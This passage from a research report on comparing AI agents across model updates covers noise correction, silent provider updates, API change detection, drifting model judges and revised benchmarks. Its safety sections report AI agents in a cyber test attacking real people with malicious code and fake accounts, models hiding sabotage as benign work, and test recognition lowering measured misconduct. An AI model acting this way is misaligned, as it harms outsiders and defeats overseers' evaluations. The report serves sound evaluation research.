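Correcting for variation between repeat answers can greatly reduce the measured effect of a change. Ning and Li kept the model fixed and enlarged the collection of web pages it could search, and their system answered in a single step instead of acting as an agent. The same correction applies when an agent's model is updated. On 400 questions, answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Repeat answers from an unchanged system differed 10.9% of the time, which leaves an excess of about 10 points. Accuracy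 fell by only 1.5 points.

Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 4.9%, leaves about 22 percentage points, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain most of the change.

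Each task adds (*p* − *q*)² to excess churn, where *p* is the probability that the old version solves the task and *q* is the probability that the new one does. A task that goes from never solved to always solved adds 1, while one that goes from 40% to 60% adds only 0.04. If all 100 tasks improved by 20 percentage points, the average would rise by 20 points, but excess churn would be only 4. Because excess churn mainly reflects large changes on individual tasks, it should be reported alongside the average. Ning and Li also counted the clearest changes directly. On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers given before the change agreed with each other, and so did the two given after it, but the second pair contradicted the first.

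The baseline has to come from the agents in question. The mid-range agent in AgentLens that had mixed results on 16 of 32 cases would get different results on 20% to 30% of cases from one run to the next, so 28 flips in 100 could be entirely noise. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only two of the 50 desktop tasks described earlier, so two of its runs would differ on fewer than 2% of tasks, and 28 flips in 100 after an update would be strong evidence of a real change.

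### Safety scores of chat models

The two GPT-4 snapshots also differed in how often they refused questions. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. The March version answered 21% of them and the June version 5%. With a popular jailbreak added, the rates were 78% and 31%. On these measures the update made GPT-4 safer. But the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, because the June version often replied that it had no personal opinions. An evaluator who tested only the harmful questions would have missed this drop, the largest of the three. Some developers would want the no-opinion reply, while others would count it as over-refusal.

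GPT-3.5, which the same company updated over the same three months, moved in the opposite direction on plain harmful questions, answering 2% before the update and 8% after. The jailbreak worked nearly every time on both versions.

The widest comparison of successive versions is Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*. They took four families of open-weight chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), with three generations of each, and ran five tests related to trustworthiness:

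- TruthfulQA, on truthful answers to factual questions.
- BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, on social bias and stereotypes.
- ToxiGen, on recognising toxic statements.
- XSTest, on telling requests a model should refuse from harmless ones.

Fan and colleagues ran five 200-item tests on three generations of each of four model families, averaging the results over three wordings of the prompt. The 40 changes in score between successive generations averaged 8.00 points, ignoring direction. To estimate how much of this movement chance could explain, the researchers pooled each family's results over its three generations and simulated scores as if all three had the same underlying rate. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, so the real changes were 3.6 times as large.

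Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were downward. A newer generation was only slightly more likely to score better than worse.

Scores changed by 8 points on average, but the size of the change varied widely. The median change, calculated from the published scores, was 5.7 points, and four changes of more than 20 points pull the mean up. Gemma's score on BBQ rose from 30.3% to 65.0% in one step. Qwen's rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%, so comparing only the first and third generations would show a change of only about two points. The average change also differed by model family. It was 11.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Mistral, and Mistral's was not far above what chance would produce.

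The 8-point figure is weak evidence about today's agents because none of the models tested acted as an agent. The models had at most 12 billion weights, and the researchers ran them in compressed form and limited answers to 64 tokens. Four of the five tests were non-standard variants, and simple rules produced the answer key for two of those. The new model was also bigger than the old one in three of the eight steps between generations.

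The prime-number case raises a further doubt. Fan and colleagues turned ToxiGen and XSTest into two-answer questions, and a model's score on such a test can change a lot if the model becomes more likely to say "yes", even if it is no better or worse at telling toxic from harmless content. They did not keep the answers to individual items, so nobody can check whether this happened or calculate the churn from their data. The audit does give good evidence for the narrower claim that a safety score measured on one generation of a small chat model is a poor guide to the next generation's score on the same test.

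### Safety scores of agents

Whether an agent's safety score rises or falls after a model update can depend on the test. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people's systems depend on.

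Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's covers its alignment tests taken together and AISI's covers one kind of scenario. A model can improve on most tests and get worse on one, just as Opus 4.7 improved overall but got worse on code. For safety, the one worse result may matter more than the average, as it does when failures are rare but catastrophic. OpenAI also has an interest in the more favourable summary, though AISI's result doesn't measure how the model behaves in general.

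Refusals also complicate these comparisons. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and recorded refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. If a new version refuses more of a test's tasks, its misconduct rate can fall even though it behaves no better on the tasks it accepts. For example, an agent that misbehaves on 10% of the tasks it attempts will have a misconduct rate of 10% if it attempts every task in the test, but 5% if it refuses half. Testers can avoid this by reporting the refusal rate and calculating misconduct only over attempted tasks, although the tasks the new version still attempts may be an easier or harder selection than before.

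A change in what the agent reports about its own work can have a similar effect. In another comparison, AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage a task. In the cases where it continued the sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about it while presenting the work as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the less capable Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know the cause. A judge that read only the final messages would catch a smaller share of Mythos Preview's sabotage than of the other two models', and might rank the three in the wrong order.

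### When the newer model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it might be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This distorts comparisons mainly when versions recognise tests at different rates. Newer models may do so more often, which would change the safety score for a reason unrelated to safety.

Suppose both versions of an agent misbehave in 10% of the runs they take to be real and never in runs they recognise as tests. The old version recognises 20% of the test runs and the new one 60%. The measured misconduct rate is the share of unrecognised runs multiplied by 10%:

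old version: 0.8 × 10% = 8%

new version: 0.4 × 10% = 4%

The score suggests that the update halved the risk, yet both versions behave identically when they believe the stakes are real.

A 2026 case shows how hard it is to tell this apart from real improvement. In July, during an AISI cybersecurity test, agents built on Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

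AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. The model often answered that an attack would be harmful when asked directly, but still attacked in runs where it was not asked.

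When Anthropic restarted runs from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). In AISI's replay, newer Claude models also attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. We can't tell which is right from the attack rate alone, because either would lower it.

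Changing only how realistic the test looks would give better evidence. If the newer models attacked more as the signs of a test disappeared, recognizing the test had been holding them back. If their attack rate stayed low, training would be the better explanation.

A model's statements about being tested are also an unreliable guide to why it behaves as it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. Evidence that the targets were real did not reduce the attacks, so the claim that they were simulated looks more like an excuse for the attacks than their cause. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes it less useful to compare only the runs where neither version mentions a test.

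Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour in that case deserves less weight, since the model may behave well because it has detected the test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness. A comparison of two versions of an agent should therefore report each version's safety score alongside how often it mentioned being tested. If misconduct fell from 8% to 4%, the improvement is easier to believe if those mentions stayed level than if they tripled.

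## Can a model change while its name stays the same?

The previous section compared versions with different names or dates. A model can also change while keeping the same name, and then outsiders may not know there are two versions to compare.

### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured how well outsiders can track changes to a model after its release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine companies that develop models and sell access to them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which serve models from several developers.

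One rater answered 29 questions about each developer, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and quotation for every score. The other author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
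|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin (request by its exact identifier every time) | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a served response to the evaluation of the model behind it | 0 of 9 |

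The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Most publish serious safety results, but these are hard to connect to the model a customer is using.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for models named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not specify which of them produced the results.

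Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it evaluated, though not for every result. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers get.

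Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two flag changes that matter for safety. Seven of the developers run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

The same model name can also refer to different services at different companies. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. A refusal rate measured through one service may therefore be wrong for the other.

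Hosts can tie a name more firmly to a model. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files, so any change to the files produces a different code. Old versions remain available under their own codes, so an evaluator who records the code can test the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

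Hashes would be weaker evidence for models whose files are secret. Outsiders can't calculate the hash of files they can't see, so they would have to trust the company's hash, as they have to trust its snapshot names.

Outsiders could run their own tests instead, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that may restrict this. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the card, bans benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as a restriction because a company could apply it to benchmarking. That is a broad reading for a university researcher who builds no product. But Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect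 good-faith benchmarking for research or oversight.

A second audit reached a similar result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reviewed the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. It looked for three things: a version number for the model the company evaluated, an identifier in the API for the model it serves, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

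The audit also ran four small experiments on live services. Behaviour varied between hosts of the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated testing. Without a public link between the served model and an evaluated one, the audit could not attribute these differences to a cause.

Both audits measure disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show whether or how much it changed its models. Evidence of actual changes has to come from companies' own admissions or from repeated testing.

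### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that the product had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026), published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly weaker work, much shorter waits |
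| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to a session after more than an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The model, the API, and the names Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed the same throughout. On March 1, a test of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on its default settings would have measured the original agent. On April 1, the same test would have measured an agent that reasoned less and sometimes lost its memory of why it had acted. By April 12, the effort setting was back to high and the bug was gone.

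Anthropic had tested two of the changes before release. Medium effort made the agent slightly less capable in these tests, and the company accepted this in exchange for speed. It explained the choice in a message in the product, but most users kept the new default, and many were unhappy with the results. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in scores from the instruction to write less. Anthropic found the 3% drop only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

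The bug was harder to find. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which would never happen in an ordinary benchmark run because the agent works straight through the task. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic then made it harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

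Under this report's definition, the bug was a silent update that the provider did not know about. Silent updates can therefore be unintentional, and a promise to disclose every change would not have covered this one.

Outsiders noticed the decline but had trouble explaining it. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. In her analysis, occasions when the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

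Laurenzo linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that this change did not reduce the reasoning itself. The timing of the rise better fits the lower effort setting of March 4. But Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes, so those changes may not explain all of it.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less capable, so that it can catch problems sooner.

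### What a daily benchmark can detect

MarginLab, a group independent of the model companies, runs Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day to catch declines like these. It started this tracker after an earlier episode in 2025, when Anthropic acknowledged that faults had degraded Claude. According to the tracker's description, quoted in qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. The tracker therefore measures the product that customers receive, but it can't separate model changes from harness changes because it doesn't hold the harness fixed.

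In January 2026, the tracker, which then ran 50 tasks a day, flagged a decline. A member of the Claude Code team replied that a fault had entered the harness on January 26 and that Anthropic had rolled it back on January 28, but did not say how the fault had affected scores. The fault is a plausible cause of at least part of the decline, but nobody has established that it was.

A single day of such testing is weak evidence. At a pass rate of 58% on 50 tasks, the formula from the first section gives a standard error of:

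√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points

The 95% margin on a day's 50 results is 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points. A daily score anywhere from 44% to 72% would be consistent with an agent whose true rate is 58%. Pooling results narrows the margin slowly, to about 5 points for a week (350 results) and 2.5 points for a 30-day month (1,500 results).

These margins are calculated as if every result came from a task newly drawn from a large pool. If the same 50 tasks are used each day, chance will move the score less, as it did for Devstral-2 in the second section. The margin roughly halved there, and halving the daily margin here would still leave it at about 7 points.

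The instruction for Claude Code to write less was in effect for four days, which would give the tracker 200 results and a margin of 6.8 points, or 3.4 if repetition halves it. Anthropic's own evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the tracker could easily have missed a drop of that size. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, long enough for a daily tracker to detect a drop of two or three points.

More tasks would help, but agent benchmarks are expensive. MarginLab said its 50 daily tasks cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices.

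### One GPT-4o snapshot, opposite results

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gave opposite results in May and June 2026, although a dated snapshot is not supposed to change.

In each round of this experiment, the agent picks one of 11 strategies, such as solving the problem step by step or arguing by analogy. A second model, DeepSeek-chat, writes one answer with that strategy and another with a fixed baseline strategy, and the judge, GPT-4o, chooses the better one. Each strategy has a weight that sets how often the agent picks it. The weight rises after a win and falls after a loss, so the agent gradually adopts the strategies its judge prefers.

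Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The agent trains on text tasks and then on visual ones, and a second copy trains on visual tasks only. The coupling coefficient compares their final weights:

coupling = distance between the two sets of weights / length of the visual-only set

Each set of weights is a vector of 11 numbers. A score of zero means that the text training left no trace, and Liu calls any score above 0.5 strong. In May, eight runs averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the snapshot.

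Chance can't explain a gap this large, but other causes can. The calls went through api2d, a proxy service that passes requests on to OpenAI. The proxy could have sent the June requests to a different model, altered them or returned errors. In each case, the experimenter would see the same snapshot name.

The exact zeros also look more like a technical fault than a change in the model's preferences. The agent picks its strategies at random, so even a judge without preferences should leave the two copies with slightly different weights. The formula gives a coupling of exactly zero if the weights never changed, which could happen if the program received no readable verdicts. In another GPT-4o test in the same paper, preference and accuracy were both zero, and Liu excluded the result as a data artefact. Exact zeros also appeared in 83% of the runs with one Alibaba model as judge, and in 97%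 of the runs in which DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers.

The strongest evidence against a lasting update comes from Liu's follow-up. On June 27, Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and found strong coupling again. Five runs of the original procedure averaged 1.25, and none gave zero. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot between May and June, this test should have given zeros too. The paper describes a DMXAPI test as a replication through the official API, but states elsewhere that nobody attempted a replication through that API.

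A temporary fault at OpenAI could explain the results, but a fault at the proxy or in the experiment's own software explains them at least as well, so the case is not good evidence that OpenAI changes its dated snapshots. Saving the judge's raw replies and sending the same requests directly to OpenAI on the same day would have distinguished most of these explanations. The case is still a useful warning about relying on a model as a judge, because a researcher who had run the experiment only in June would have published the opposite conclusion.

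### How outsiders detect a change

Some changes do reach the API. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the bugs. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* as a reason for outsiders to monitor models themselves.

Monitoring a model by rerunning a benchmark is too expensive to do often. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper methods send the model the same short prompts at different times and check whether the outputs still come from the same probability distribution, without measuring how good the model is.

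Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Suppose a tester collects ten responses in March and ten in June and measures the difference between the two groups. The tester then mixes all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and measures the difference again, repeating this thousands of times. If the model has not changed, the month labels are arbitrary, and the real difference should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the tester has good evidence of a change.

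The methods differ mainly in what they compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing (2025) compares the text of responses. In its standard form, it uses 25 prompts and the first 50 tokens of each response. It counts the positions at which two responses differ, then checks whether responses from the same period are more alike than responses from different periods. This works on any model that returns text, but it needs many samples because the text varies a lot at random.

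Token probabilities contain more information. Some APIs return each token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x", requests one token, and records these values. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because of the rounding described in the second section, so the test averages them over repeated requests. It then measures change as the average size of the shift per token. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0, the shifts are 0.3 and 0.2, and the measure is 0.25.

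The researchers compared the methods on five small open-weight models, which they altered by training them a little further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
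|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of responses | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Model equality testing does better with other settings. In the 2026 paper, a version at temperature 0 reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The main obstacle to log probability tracking is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

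The 2026 method uses only the model's output text, and it relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, most prompts produce the same first token every time. With these prompts, tiny rounding differences decide the result, so the first token varies between the two. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model always returns the same one.

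To find such prompts, the tester sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then samples each one 50 times as a reference and later checks five of them with three requests each. If two answers to a prompt are still equally likely, all three requests will match a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would match by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). This method reached an accuracy of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, at a cost of about $2 a year.

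### Changes in live services

Both methods have found changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to check 189 endpoints (each a single model at a single provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models.

They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. One of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is the snapshot Liu tested. It showed no change between June and December 2025. Liu's tests came later, so this result can't establish what happened in 2026, but it is better evidence of how OpenAI treats its dated snapshots than a single experiment through a proxy.

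The count probably misses small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when the average shift was above 1.0, meaning a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift also had to be far outside the endpoint's usual fluctuation.

The researchers also could not confirm most of what they found. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

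The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate. The difference may come from the choice of endpoints or the more sensitive threshold, and eight changes are too few for a precise estimate.

A public changelog confirmed one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the host Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many weights. Anyone who ran a benchmark under the old name before and after that date tested two different models. Together AI disclosed the switch, but an evaluator who did not read the changelog would have missed it.

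On this evidence, model names are least reliable for open-weight models at third-party hosts. There is less evidence about the closed models behind most leading agents, because many services do not expose token probabilities and some hide the beginning of the model's reasoning.

Providers could also evade these tests by recognising the prompts and giving stored answers. The researchers consider this unlikely, since being caught would harm a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

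### From a detected change to an agent's score

This kind of detector can show that outputs have changed, but not whether the model has become better or worse. The 2026 method can usually distinguish a model from a copy trained for one extra step on a single example, a change that would be unlikely to affect any benchmark score. In one case from the 2025 study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens' text changed, probably because the host had altered the software that converts tokens to text.

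The methods also can't distinguish a model update from a change in the servers that run the model. New graphics processors or updated serving software can shift the probabilities slightly and set off an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose these changes too, because any lasting shift in outputs can make research harder to reproduce. That is a reasonable standard for disclosure, but withdrawing a benchmark score after every such shift would discard many scores that were still accurate.

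The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious for agents. All three Claude Code changes happened in the product, so a detector that queried the API would have missed them while customers were using a worse agent. Even at the API, a test of the first token can miss a change that appears only later in a response, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens and dozens of tool calls, and these tests cover only a small part of what determines its score.

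The two kinds of monitoring therefore work best together. An hourly check that costs a few dollars a year can show when the model behind the API changed, and the evaluator can then spend money on repeated benchmark runs to compare the model before and after that date. Chauvin and colleagues intend their method for this use. The comparison requires a pinned model or recent benchmark results from before the change, because outsiders usually can't test the old model once the provider has replaced it. Tracking changes to the harness requires a separate record of its version and settings for every run. Abraham and Bucknall include changes to such components among their proposed triggers for disclosure.

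## Did the agent change, or did the test?

An agent's score can change even when its model, harness and settings stay the same, because the test itself can change. Maintainers repair or remove tasks. Evaluators replace the language model that grades the work, or bring in new human reviewers. In customer-service tests such as tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so updating that model changes the conversations the agent has to handle. Some tasks also depend on websites and software packages that change independently of the test.

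Many of these changes improve the test. They cause trouble when someone compares a new agent's score on the new test with an old agent's score on the old test and attributes the whole difference to the change of agent.

### New versions of a model judge

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much grading changes from one version of a judge to the next. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. Twelve models each graded the same 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian national exam. Because the essays stayed the same, any difference between two versions came from the judge or from the platform that served it.

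| Old and new judge | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could plausibly produce, and they had no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one step and much stricter in the next, so an evaluator could not have predicted the second shift from the first.

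Sunkavalli had expected a judge's agreement with human graders to stay the same while its strictness changed, which would have made the change in strictness hard to notice. Sunkavalli measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. None of the five new versions passed the equivalence test, which required the data to show that a new version's kappa was within 0.02 of the old version's. Failing this test does not prove that agreement changed, but agreement clearly improved in two of the five cases and clearly worsened in two others.

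Correlation with human scores is a poor way to check a judge's strictness, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score would leave the correlation the same. The twelve judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient.

The study graded essays, not agents, and used a single hosting platform. Judges in agent tests often answer a yes-or-no question about the result, so their strictness may matter less. But strictness can still change pass-or-fail results. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference scores but failed under Nova Lite's.

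A small set of saved answers is enough to catch most changes of this size. When both versions of a judge graded the same 20 essays, a standard statistical test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the shift in four of the five cases. Detecting the remaining shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical remaining error of about 7 points. Much of the judges' disagreement with humans about individual essays remained after calibration.

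### A stricter human reviewer

Human reviewers differ in strictness too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches. They checked nine aspects of each interview, including delays, interruptions and frozen video, and the researchers combined the results into one index.

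Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until late May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. B's stricter scoring kept the raw average almost flat over the five months and hid an improvement in the index, which rose by 0.53 standard deviations after the researchers corrected for who did the scoring.

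Zhang and Esposito split a change in the raw average into three parts:

change in average score = change in the agent + change in the reviewer mix + change in noise

The second part is the change in each reviewer's share of the interviews, multiplied by that reviewer's severity and added up over all reviewers. On May 9, reviewer A scored every interview. On August 10, reviewer B scored 112 of 260, or 43%, so the change in the mix of reviewers changed the raw average by 0.43 × (−0.79) = −0.34 standard deviations. Over the same period, the corrected score rose by 0.48 and the raw average by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). The 0.48 still contains noise from the particular interviews in each batch, which the researchers reduced by smoothing across batches.

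The agent's part also includes the effect of anything else that changed between batches. For example, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May, and the recordings didn't include the job information needed to correct for this.

Reviewer B's strictness varied by category. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed about frozen video. They tended to differ on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and to agree on whether something had happened. B also reported fewer critical failures than A. Adding the same correction to all of B's scores would have made some of them less accurate.

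The correction works only if the firm assigns interviews to reviewers without regard to difficulty, each reviewer's strictness stays constant, and reviewers score some of the same batches. Reviewers who share a batch are scoring the same agent, so a consistent gap between their scores has to come from the reviewers. The gap was not quite constant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine shared batches. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, show slightly faster improvement than the corrected index.

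Zhang and Esposito argue that evaluators should treat a new version of a model judge as a new reviewer. Before retiring the old version, an evaluator can have both versions grade the same batch and use the difference between their scores as the correction.

### Rising standards among voters

Overlap cannot reveal a change that all reviewers share. If they all become stricter at the same rate, the gaps between them stay the same and the agent appears to get worse.

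*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a shared change of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters choose the better answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that should not have changed, because each was a dated snapshot or had public, fixed weights.

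For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Rankings were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Harder questions could explain part of the rise in harsh votes. Adjusting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty barely reduced the rise, but the data did not include the prompts themselves. The models stayed the same, so the cause lies with the voters or the questions they ask.

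The data are votes on chat answers and end in August 2024, so the monthly figure may not apply to people who review agents today. The steadier rankings suggest having reviewers compare the old and new agents' work side by side, without knowing which is which, so that they apply the same standard to both. This precaution probably applies to agent reviews too.

### Revised tasks, environments and calculations

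Repairing a test can change scores as much as a new model does. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark that Anthropic used in its memory experiments, and found faults in 28. In 16, the instructions did not match the grader. Twelve broke after release because outside software or web content changed, and eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

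In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, the average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% because the old grader had rejected valid solutions. On another task, it fell from 53% to 37% because a fault had given agents credit for wrong answers.

The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed much the same, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release note, while the two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mainly helped agents that were strong enough to solve them.

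A test can also change when nobody revises it. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes a task in the benchmark's first version that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a method that worked one day could fail the next.

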